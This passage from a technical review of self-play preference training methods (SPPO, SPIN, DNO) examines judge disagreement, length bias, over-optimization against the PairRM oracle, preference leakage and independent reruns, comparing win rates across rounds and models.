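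With PairRM as the judge, every method improved in every round. DPO lost to both other methods throughout. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO's final model beat SPPO's. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were quite different, as the LC win rates show:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
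| SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |

IPO lost 3.72 points after the first round, more than half of what it had gained, while its PairRM score kept improving. This pattern defines over-optimization. DPO's decline in the last round is small enough to be chance. But the final IPO and SPPO models are 8.47 points apart, about four standard errors, and the two judges rank them in opposite order.

The length correction explains only part of the decline. Most of IPO's decline came in the second round, when its answers grew by more than half and its raw win rate rose. But in the third round, the raw win rates of DPO and IPO both fell by about a point, even though their answers grew longer again. Wu and colleagues point to the oracle's bias toward longer answers and to stronger regularization in SPPO's update rule, but they ran no experiment to isolate the effect of the regularization.

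PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts also determined the training settings for all three methods. Using held-out prompts guards against memorization but not against PairRM's systematic errors, which recur on new prompts. SPPO's result is more convincing because its length-controlled win rate rose in every round under a judge that had influenced neither the training pairs nor the settings.

Choosing the settings with PairRM also makes the comparison with DPO and IPO harder to interpret. If those methods over-optimize more easily, the settings that scored best with PairRM may have been poor ones when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Using a third model only to choose the settings would have made the comparison fairer.

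### The best-of-16 argument

Wu and colleagues also argue directly that SPPO did not over-optimize. They let each model write 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, picked the one with the highest PairRM score, and submitted only that one to GPT-4 Turbo. If SPPO had used up whatever useful information PairRM had to offer, this selection should no longer help. It did help:

| Model | LC win rate, one answer | LC win rate, best of 16 | Gain |
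|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, untrained | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 3.92 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 4.34 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.60 |

The result shows that PairRM could still pick out better answers from the SPPO model, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. That makes severe over-optimization unlikely. But the test relies on differences between the 16 answers, so it would have missed a trait that PairRM overrates if training had given that trait to all of them.

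The test also doesn't distinguish SPPO from its rivals, because Snorkel's model gained almost exactly as much from the selection as SPPO's final model did. Wu and colleagues list no result for applying the selection to the final IPO model, where the two judges clearly disagreed. That test would have been more informative, because if picking the best of 16 had helped there too, the argument would be weak.

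Using PairRM to select from 16 answers raised the untrained model's LC win rate by 5.34 points, nearly half of SPPO's total gain of 11.42. The original model could therefore already write many of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo rated higher. Some of SPPO's gain may come from making the model more likely to produce such an answer at the first attempt. That is a more modest achievement than teaching the model something new, but it is useful in practice, because writing 16 answers takes 16 times as much compute on every prompt, while training is done only once.

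SPPO improved on selection alone, since its first round already reached 24.79% with a single answer. The selected answers of the untrained model were also shorter, averaging 1,529 characters instead of 1,676. So PairRM does not simply pick the longest answer, and GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts confirm that its choices are informative. This slightly weakens the idea that a bias toward length explains IPO's success, although such a bias could matter more between models with very different answer lengths than among the answers of a single model.

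### Other prompts and another version of the judge

SPPO's result on Arena-Hard is evidence of a real improvement. The Mistral model's score rose from 12.6 to 18.7 in the first round, then to 20.4 and 23.3 in the next two. The total gain is more than four times its approximate standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The improvement also extended beyond AlpacaEval's prompts. However, GPT-4 was again the judge, and Wu and colleagues list no separate length-corrected score.

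The results for the Llama model were less favourable. Over three rounds of SPPO, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.73% to 38.77%. Over the same rounds, *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8, and its MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.97 and then 7.93.

The Arena-Hard decline is 1.2 points on 500 prompts, which is well within sampling error, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues exaggerate when they call it a "severe performance collapse". The second and third rounds added seven points on AlpacaEval but seem to have added nothing measurable on the other two tests. The first round may have helped on those two tests, but their tables list no scores on them for the untrained Llama model.

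They also tested the released SPPO models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a second judge. They call the two judges "GPT-4" and "GPT-4 Turbo", but both appear to be versions of GPT-4 Turbo, judging by the names of the configuration files. With the second judge, SPPO raised the LC win rate of the Mistral model from 18.84% to 34.90% and that of the Llama model from 28.31% to 44.79%. These gains are 16.06 and 16.48 points, compared with 11.42 and 15.85 in the original results.

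This is good evidence that the gains do not depend on one configuration of the judge, but weaker evidence that they hold across judges in general, because two versions of the same model probably share most of their preferences. The retest also shows that the absolute scores mean little. The untrained Llama model gained more than five points from the new judge and a fresh set of answers, more than SPPO added in either of its last two rounds.

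### Confident verdicts on similar answers

*S-SPPO* suggests that PairRM's signal goes wrong when the two answers in a training pair have nearly the same meaning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used a small encoder model to turn each answer into a vector, then measured the similarity in meaning between the winner and the loser as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A similarity *S* of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If two answers mean the same thing, a good oracle should give each about a 50% chance of winning, but PairRM often gave one a large advantage even when *S* was above 0.9. The pattern was the same with two other encoders.

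This matters because SPPO takes the estimated win rate literally. An answer with a win rate of 0.9 gets a target of 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 400, whether or not it differs in any important way from the loser. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore shrink the win rate *P* towards one half when the answers are similar:

$$
P_c=\tfrac12+(1-S)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)
$$

With *S* = 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and the target falls from 400 to 20. A second change penalizes the trained model when its internal representations of the two answers are nearly the same. The penalty is meant to keep the model able to distinguish the answers.

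The lay summary of *S-SPPO* goes further and calls PairRM's choices between such answers arbitrary, which the measurements do not quite establish. SPPO keeps only the two answers that PairRM scored furthest apart, which favours pairs with a large margin. Answers with very similar vectors can also differ in important ways. For example, two solutions to a sum may share every word except the result, and PairRM would be right to strongly prefer the correct one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that general encoders can miss such details in mathematics and code.

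The effect of the correction roughly shows how much damage these verdicts do. On Llama, with the second judge, shrinking the win rates raised the final LC win rate from 44.79% to 46.16%, and both changes together raised it to 47.46%. On Arena-Hard, the final score was 31.5, versus 29.8 for ordinary SPPO. These are single runs with differences close to the sampling error, so PairRM's overconfidence seems to be a real flaw that accounts for little of SPPO's gain.

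### GPT-4 Turbo in every role

Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for every role in DNO's training and evaluation, so their results contain no disagreement between judges like the one between PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts still differed when the question changed.

During training, GPT-4 Turbo rated answers on the six-point rubric. In the smaller DNO run, the average ratings developed as follows:

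| Answers sampled | 7B model's average rating | GPT-4 Turbo's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.46 | 4.99 |
| After round 1 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| After round 2 | 5.25 | 4.59 |

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 Turbo used the rubric to rate the small model's answers well above its own. On AlpacaEval, even after a third round, GPT-4 Turbo preferred its own answers in about three out of four comparisons. The two measures use different prompts and criteria. The rubric awards points for listed qualities, while on AlpacaEval the judge chooses which of two answers a person would prefer. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if the model had learned to satisfy the rubric faster than it had learned to write better answers.

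Rosset and colleagues noticed that the ratings of the gold responses fell, although GPT-4 Turbo had written them in advance. They could not say whether this was harmless or a symptom of a deeper problem. In DNO-Restrictive, the variant that trains only on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer won, the gold responses still averaged 4.87 at the same stage. If both runs used the same prompts in the same order, the rating of a gold response depends on the answers rated alongside it, and the ratings are more useful for ranking answers to one prompt than for measuring progress.

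The MT-Bench results are the other reason to doubt the gains. In DNO's larger run, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 after the second round to 6.97 after the sixth, barely above its starting score, while the LC win rate more than doubled. Each MT-Bench question has two turns, and the first is closer to AlpacaEval, where the model answers only once. The first-turn score fell from 7.72 before training to 7.28 at the end, while the LC win rate tripled. The small net improvement on MT-Bench came entirely from the second turn.

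Rosset and colleagues trust MT-Bench less because it has only 80 questions, but they make that point about a different experiment, DNO-Lookahead. In that experiment, they collected the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the original model on them once. That lowered the raw win rate from 24.97% to 18.28% but raised the MT-Bench score from 7.48 to 7.70.

The point has some force, because the decline alone is weak evidence. If single grades vary with a standard deviation of about two points, an average over 160 of them has a standard error of at least 0.16. A fall of 0.45 would then be about two standard errors of the difference, and it looks larger because it is measured from the second round, which happened to be the best of the six.

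Noise alone cannot explain the contrast with AlpacaEval, and the form of judgment may matter more. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 explains its reasoning and then grades one answer at a time, whereas on AlpacaEval it chooses directly between two answers. An advantage in style could plausibly count for more in the direct choice. DNO's smaller run did better on MT-Bench, finishing at 7.48, so the weak result may be specific to the longer training.

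### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model because that model learned from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

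Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of the student trained on model *i*'s answers when model *j* is the judge. The preference-leakage score for a pair of models is

$$
\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right]
$$

where AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose two students compete, and each wins 60% of the comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. The mean is 50%, each student exceeds it by 10 points under its own teacher, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The percentage is therefore relative to the average win rate. In an evenly matched contest, a score of 24% means that a related judge adds about 12 points to that average.

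The scores below are averages over the two tests.

| Models that wrote the answers and judged | Mistral-7B student | Qwen-2.5-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Tsai and colleagues summarise the study as finding a score of about 24% when the judge and data generator are the same model, and 3% to 9% when they only belong to the same family. The 24% matches one pair in the table, GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral student. The average over all six cells is about 15%, and every large score involves Gemini. The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial, because the measure only detects disagreement between two judges and would miss a bias that both share.

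Li and colleagues also found that the smallest students within a model family had the highest scores. They suspect that small models mostly pick up surface features such as format, which a related judge then rewards. The same effect may apply to DNO's 7-billion-parameter student.

It is unclear how far the numbers apply to DNO, because the main experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. In DNO's smaller run, GPT-4 Turbo's own answers won about half of the new pairs in the first round but only one in seven in the third. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the winner in every pair, which may pass on its preferences even when the student wrote the winning text. Tsai and colleagues, whose re-implementation of DNO uses GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, warn against using the percentages to correct their results, and the same caution applies to the original paper. Leakage could account for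 part of DNO's gain, but nobody can work out how much from these figures.

SPPO is much less exposed, because its training used neither answers nor ratings from the judge.

### Human preferences

The most direct check would be to have people judge the responses. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the benchmark for quality but used GPT-4 instead because human evaluation is hard to scale and reproduce. Rosset and colleagues relied on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Tsai and colleagues state that they ran no human-preference study and used no judge from outside the GPT family.

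The papers also give little evidence of how well their oracles agree with people. Wu and colleagues write that PairRM outperforms most reward models built on language models on Auto-J, a test of pairwise judgments, and performs about as well as UltraRM-13B, which is more than 30 times as large. They give no accuracy figure and refer readers to PairRM's web page. Rosset and colleagues compare their set-up with Self-Rewarding 70B, whose judgments agreed with human labels 65% of the time at first and 80% in the last round. They believe GPT-4 Turbo is the better annotator, but they had no comparable figure for it.

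## What happened when others reran SPIN and SPPO?

A gain that holds up under a length correction and a new judge may still depend on a detail of the original training run, such as a lucky random seed or an unreported setting. Checking this requires training the model again. Later papers list many scores for SPIN and SPPO, but few come from new training runs.

### Copied scores, retests and reruns

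Researchers who need a baseline score for SPPO can copy the number from the original paper, test the model that the original team released, or train a new model with the published recipe. Copying the score adds no evidence. Testing the released model checks the evaluation, because the model generates new answers and a different judge may score them, but only training a new model shows whether the recipe works a second time.

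In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues copied SPPO's scores under the original judge, as they state, and tested the released models with a second judge, but they did not retrain SPPO. They write that they implemented iterative DPO and IPO themselves, but their LC win rates for both methods match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal, so these are almost certainly copied too. In their ablation, the row without either of their corrections repeats the scores of the released SPPO models. Without training their own SPPO model, they cannot separate the effect of the corrections from that of any other difference in training.

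Copying also makes mistakes easier. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that their method raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 14.72% to 30.84%, but 14.72% is the raw starting win rate in Wu and colleagues' table. The length-controlled starting rate is 17.11%. The DNO paper's abstract contains the same kind of error.

S-SPPO offers indirect support for SPPO. It comes from a team that shares no authors with SPPO's and, apart from two corrections, keeps the same base models, prompts, oracle and loss. Under the original judge, S-SPPO reached length-controlled (LC) win rates of 30.84% on Mistral and 40.95% on Llama, compared with SPPO's 28.53% and 38.77%. Such close results would be surprising if SPPO's original result had been a fluke.

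New training runs of SPIN and SPPO are rarer. Rosset and colleagues ran a version of SPIN as a baseline for DNO, and Tsai and colleagues ran versions of both methods alongside their DNO re-implementation. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SPIN in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* to compare it with their variant, T-SPIN, and Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reran SPPO in *RSPO* for the same reason. verl, an open-source library for training language models, also has a community recipe for SPPO, with its result given in verl's *Recipe* (2025).

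| Rerun | Base model | How it picks winners | Measure | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN variant, Rosset and colleagues | Orca-2.5 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer always wins | LC win rate, judge GPT-4 Turbo | 10.76 | 16.18 |
| SPIN variant, Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o's answer always wins | LC win rate against GPT-4o, judge GPT-4o | 31.71 | 35.17 |
| SPIN, Wang and colleagues | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Dataset's answer always wins | Average of ten tests, no judge model | 38.56 | 41.14 at best, 40.62 at the end |
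| SPIN, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Dataset's answer always wins | Average of ten tests, no judge model | 42.51 | 42.60 at best, 42.32 at the end |
| SPPO, Tang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | LC win rate, presumably with the default judge, GPT-4 Turbo | 17.11 | 29.17 at best, 24.47 at the end |
| SPPO, Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Apparently GPT-4o | LC win rate against GPT-4o, judge GPT-4o | 31.71 | 31.28 |
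| SPPO, verl | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | MATH, verl's own evaluation | 46.6 | 65.6 |

Tsai and colleagues state that each of their results comes from a single run. The other results are also given as one score per model, with no spread across runs, so we can't tell how much SPIN or SPPO scores vary between runs.

### SPIN with a stronger model's answers

Rosset and colleagues' version of SPIN always counts GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the winner and the small model's own answers as losers. It reached an LC win rate of 16.18%. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, reached 19.49%, and DNO reached 22.59% in its smaller run. The SPIN variant did much better than DNO's starting checkpoint, but hardly better than the finished Orca-2.5, which reached 15.90% through ordinary fine-tuning alone.

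This rerun used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the winning answers, whereas the published SPIN recipe takes them from the model's own fine-tuning data. Chen, Deng and colleagues assume that one round of fine-tuning leaves a gap between the model's answers and those references, and that SPIN can close it. GPT-4 Turbo's answers may differ from the model's own in obvious ways such as length and layout, so the loss can fall a long way just because the model has learned those differences. But GPT-4 Turbo's answers are probably better than the original references, so the change may also have helped. The score of 16.18% is therefore evidence about the rule of always treating the reference answer as the winner, but not about SPIN as a whole.

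Tsai and colleagues applied the same rule to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o writing the winning answers. The LC win rate against GPT-4o rose by 3.46 points and the raw win rate by 6.48, while the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,207 characters. The LC gain against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was only 0.66 points. Tsai and colleagues explicitly say that their setup also differed from the original recipe.

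Under length control, both teams found that always preferring the stronger model's answer (the SPIN rule) works less well than letting the annotator decide. In Tsai and colleagues' ablation, full DNO reached an LC win rate of 43.90% against GPT-4o, almost nine points more than the SPIN rule. But the raw win rates were nearly equal, at 41.77% and 41.99%, and full DNO's answers were much longer. The case against the SPIN rule therefore depends on a length correction that Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated for answers this long.

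### SPIN on its original data

Wang and colleagues came much closer to the original experiment. They started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, drew 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k, and used the dataset's answers as winners. They trained for five rounds instead of four, and they describe a training set of 50,000 pairs in every round, whereas the original recipe added the previous round's pairs from the second round on. Their team shares no members with the SPIN team, but they were proposing a competing method and so had less reason to tune SPIN carefully.

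They evaluated the models on ten tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge, common sense and instruction following. None uses a judge model, so length bias and preference leakage are not a concern. IFEval, the instruction-following test, automatically checks whether responses to about 500 prompts meet simple requirements, such as a minimum number of words. The table below separates it from the other nine tests because its results were very different.

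| SPIN on Zephyr | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten tests | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| IFEval | 2.76 | 8.12 | 7.95 | 14.46 | 22.25 | 22.88 |
| Average of the other nine | 42.53 | 43.62 | 43.38 | 44.10 | 43.00 | 42.59 |

The rerun also found a gain, but it was smaller and less steady than in the original paper. The rerun's average score peaked in the third round, 2.58 points above the start, and then fell slightly. In the original paper, the average over six tests rose in every round, by 5.02 points in total. The two sets of tests only partly overlap, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

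The overall average fell only slightly between the third and fifth rounds because the IFEval score rose by more than eight points. The average of the other nine tests fell by 1.51 points, back to where it had begun. After five rounds of SPIN, practically all of the remaining improvement was in IFEval.

Even SPIN's IFEval gain may partly be the recovery of an ability the model family already had. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, but it scored only 2.76% on IFEval before SPIN, compared with 23.63% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 in the same evaluation. Either the fine-tuning or the format of the test prompts had apparently lowered Zephyr's score. Across all ten tests, Zephyr's best SPIN model averaged 41.14%, still below the base Mistral model's 42.51%.

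Ordinary fine-tuning improved Zephyr nearly as much as SPIN did. When Wang and colleagues trained the model for two epochs on the same number of UltraChat examples, its average score rose to 40.65%. SPIN's best round was about half a point higher, and its last round was level with this baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples reached 42.01%, higher than any round of SPIN. This contradicts one of the main arguments of the original paper, in which Chen, Deng and colleagues found that another epoch of fine-tuning lowered the average. The tests and training settings differ, so the rerun doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, but it suggests that SPIN's advantage over more fine-tuning is fragile.

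SPIN did not meaningfully improve Mistral-7B-v0.1. The model's average went from 42.51% to 42.60% in the first round, fell to 41.30% by the fourth, and recovered to 42.32% in the fifth. This is a less faithful test of SPIN, which assumes the model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had not. Still, fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the same model to 44.17%, so the data could improve it, but SPIN did not produce that gain with a quarter of the examples.

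### Why might SPIN decline?

Wang and colleagues argue that SPIN's loss function makes training unstable when the model's own answer becomes identical to the reference answer. The two log ratios in the loss then cancel, so the loss equals log 2 whatever the model does, and every model minimises it equally well.

A constant loss has zero gradient, so it would leave the model unchanged, which is how SPIN is meant to stop. The conclusion therefore does not quite follow. The more realistic danger is that the answers become similar in quality but not identical. Training would then keep pushing the model towards the designated winner in each pair and away from the loser, even though the two are about equally good.

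Their second explanation is that SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, which is the previous round's model, but the current model generates text using only its own probabilities. In almost half of the second-round training examples Wang and colleagues examined, the dataset's answer had a higher reward than the model's own answer but a lower probability.

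T-SPIN addresses both problems. It removes the reference model and adds an answer from the original, untrained model as a third text:

$$
\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)
$$

Here ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), *y* is the dataset's answer, *y'* comes from the previous round's model, *y*₀ comes from the original model, and α and β are weights. The first term trains the model to prefer the dataset's answer to the previous round's answer. The second trains it to prefer the previous round's answer to the original model's, and this comparison remains informative when the first no longer is.

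T-SPIN's average on Zephyr rose in all five rounds and reached 43.47%. About 70% of its lead over SPIN's best round comes from IFEval. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the second term, and therefore without a third answer or a reference model. It improved more slowly, but its average still rose slightly in the last two rounds, from 41.63% to 41.64% and then 41.79%. If the disappearing difference between the two answers had caused SPIN's decline, this version should have declined too. The reference model is the more likely cause, although differences of this size between single runs are not conclusive.

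### SPPO over nine rounds

Tang and colleagues did the most informative rerun of SPPO. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, PairRM, the UltraFeedback prompts and the default settings, but trained for nine rounds instead of three. Two of the six authors, Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, had also worked on SPPO itself, so the team probably followed the recipe correctly, but the rerun is not fully independent.

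| Round | Original LC win rate | Rerun LC win rate | Rerun raw win rate | Rerun length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
| 4 | – | 28.45 | 30.20 | 2,257 |
| 5 | – | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 6 | – | 28.03 | 30.99 | 2,435 |
| 7 | – | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 8 | – | 22.94 | 28.26 | 2,691 |
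| 9 | – | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

The first three rounds closely reproduce the original result. The rerun's LC win rate was slightly higher than the original's in each round, and by the third the gap was only 0.64 points, far less than the sampling error. The rerun's answers were also a little shorter. At least for this model and this test, SPPO's headline gain does not depend on one lucky run.

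The gains stopped after the third round. The LC win rate averaged 28.4% over rounds 3 to 6, with no meaningful differences between those rounds, then fell to an average of 24.3% over the last three. By the ninth round, the model had lost about two fifths of its peak gain over the untrained model. Wu and colleagues happened to stop at or near the best round.

The raw win rate showed little sign of this. It was 29.75% in the third round and still 28.57% in the ninth, because the answers had grown by two thirds between those rounds. Wu and colleagues' claim that SPPO lengthens answers only moderately is accurate for the first three rounds, but the answers kept growing after that.

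Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization of PairRM. The falling LC win rate and growing length fit this explanation well. Repeated prompts may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one part per round, so if they kept this division, the prompts began to repeat in the fourth round. The model still wrote new answers each time, but it may have learned patterns that work only on the training prompts.

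The decline does not seem to begin with a loss of variety in the first three rounds. Tang and colleagues measured the similarity of 16 answers to the same prompt with Self-BLEU, a score that is higher when the answers share more phrases. SPPO's score rose only from 0.751 in the first round to 0.758 in the third. PairRM therefore still had different answers to choose from, which helps explain why picking the best of 16 kept working in the original paper.

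### Keeping the model near its starting point

SPPO does not limit the total distance from the original model, so Tang and colleagues' RSPO adds a penalty for it:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}+\lambda R(\pi_\theta,\mu)
$$

Here μ is the original model, *R* measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for *R* is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(π_θ/μ) over the trained model's answers. It becomes large when the trained model often writes answers that are very unlikely under the original model. The forward divergence instead averages log(μ/π_θ) over the original model's answers.

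With a mixture of forward and reverse divergence, the Mistral model reached an LC win rate of 35.44% in the third round, 6.27 points above the SPPO rerun. With reverse divergence alone, it reached 34.21%. The improvement is large, but the comparison favours RSPO. Tang and colleagues compared several penalties and strengths on AlpacaEval 2.0, whereas SPPO ran at its default settings. Changing only the strength of the forward penalty moved the final score from 32.24% to 35.44%, so some of RSPO's lead could come from choosing the settings that happened to score best on the test.

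RSPO keeps the model close to its starting point, while T-SPIN trains it to avoid its original answers. Both teams report steadier training. These opposite methods may both have helped because the SPPO runs began with a well-tuned chat model that was worth staying close to, while the SPIN runs began with a weaker one. The decline in later rounds may not have the same cause in every self-play method.

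### Other oracles and other tasks

A stronger oracle seems to help SPPO. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a general preference model with 8 billion parameters instead of PairRM, which has 0.4 billion. They report that SPPO with the larger oracle performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM, which had an LC win rate of 43.66%. SPPO with PairRM reached 38.77%, so the larger oracle appears to add about five points. Training also takes more compute, because the oracle is as large as the model being trained.

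They also list an LC win rate of 50.54% for SPPO on Gemma-2-2B-IT. Such a high score for a model with only about 2 billion parameters is another reason not to read AlpacaEval scores as a measure of general ability.

verl tested SPPO on a very different kind of task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, improved from 46.6 to 65.6 on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, after 20 epochs of training. The recipe uses the MATH dataset for training as well, so the result concerns practice on one type of problem and says little about SPPO's original claim, which was about general conversation. The recipe's documentation also warns that verl's evaluation may not match the official one for this model. Some of the 19 points may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form that the evaluation expects. Two other people wrote the implementation, but they thank Yue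 Wu and Quanquan Gu, both authors of SPPO, for contributions and guidance.

### A rerun that failed

Both successful reruns of SPPO thus had some involvement from its original authors. The only one without it, by Tsai and colleagues, produced no gain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and let GPT-4o judge its answers against those of two opponents. Their own runs of online DPO, in which the model writes two answers at a time and an annotator picks the better one, did no better:

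| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 2,237 |
| SPPO | 31.28 | 34.22 | 45.85 | 2,241 |
| Online DPO | 29.92 | 32.55 | 42.21 | 2,076 |

Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method from these runs. They tried only two learning rates for each, and in their experiments the choice between those two changed the win rate against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, which could easily hide a real benefit.

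Other signs suggest that the settings did not suit SPPO. The lower of the two learning rates was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate in S-SPPO. But Tsai and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and usually needs a higher rate, so it is hard to say whether theirs was too high or too low. After SPPO, the answers were almost exactly as long as before and the LC win rate against GPT-4o barely changed, as would be expected if the training had hardly altered the model's behaviour. The drop of nearly four points against the older GPT-4 fits that explanation less well.

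Their caution is justified, but the failure is still some evidence, because DNO improved the same base model considerably with the same limited learning-rate search. SPPO may need more careful tuning than DNO, or it may be less useful for a newer model that has already had extensive preference training. A team running SPPO independently shouldn't expect the published gain at the first attempt.

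## What did the independent re-implementation of DNO find?

DNO has done better than SPPO in independent tests. Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. None of them was on the Microsoft team, and they know of no earlier independent re-implementation. Three rounds of training raised the LC win rate against GPT-4o from 31.71% to 45.32% for one small model and from 6.77% to 18.44% for another. Their paper appeared in 2026, but they ran every experiment in the second half of 2024, with the models of that time.

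It is less clear what these gains consist of, because the answers also became much longer and GPT-4o both guided the training and judged the result.

### The set-up

Tsai and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and largely followed DNO's practical recipe, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4 Turbo. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used a different third in each round, as in DNO's smaller original run. They trained with LoRA and merged the added parameters into the model after each round.

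The re-implementation used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts but changed the judge and the opponents, so its scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in the original paper. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against GPT-4o's own answers and, separately, against those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4o had also written the gold responses and rated the answers used in training.

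The recipe also differs from the original in some details:

- Rosset and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to justify each rating in up to 100 words. The re-implementation asks for the bare numbers.
- GPT-4o always saw the gold response last, so any preference for a position in the list affects that answer on every prompt.
- The smaller one-point margin applies only when the model's answer beats the gold response. In the original it also applies between two of the model's own answers.
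- Rosset and colleagues automatically counted very repetitive answers as losers. Tsai and colleagues removed answers with certain degenerate character sequences before the rating, so the model never learned to avoid them.

The last difference may matter for answer length, since a model that repeats itself can go on until it reaches the token limit.

### Win rates and answer lengths

The main results, with GPT-4o as the preference oracle, were as follows.

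| Model and round | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw against GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 62.19 | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.01 | 43.04 | 61.44 | 68.45 | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.57 | 44.66 | 64.87 | 71.37 | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.32 | 48.26 | 70.18 | 74.60 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 6.77 | 5.47 | 18.40 | 18.66 | 1,375 |
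| Round 1 | 9.94 | 10.64 | 33.62 | 35.12 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 13.62 | 13.45 | 38.67 | 40.17 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.44 | 18.53 | 38.20 | 37.85 | 7,506 |

Against GPT-4o, the LC gains are 13.61 points for Llama and 11.67 for Mistral, compared with 11.83 for DNO's original run on the same prompts. The gains are this close partly by coincidence, since the judge and opponent differed, but the method clearly did not depend on Orca-2.5 or on GPT-4 Turbo. Llama's raw gain of 12.75 points is about five standard errors, so the choice of test prompts cannot explain it. Overlap between training and test prompts is also unlikely to explain it. Tsai and colleagues found only 13 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions word for word in UltraFeedback, although they did not search for close paraphrases.

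In the final evaluation against GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, a difference that is not statistically significant. GPT-4o was also the judge, and the Llama model had been trained for three rounds on GPT-4o's ratings.

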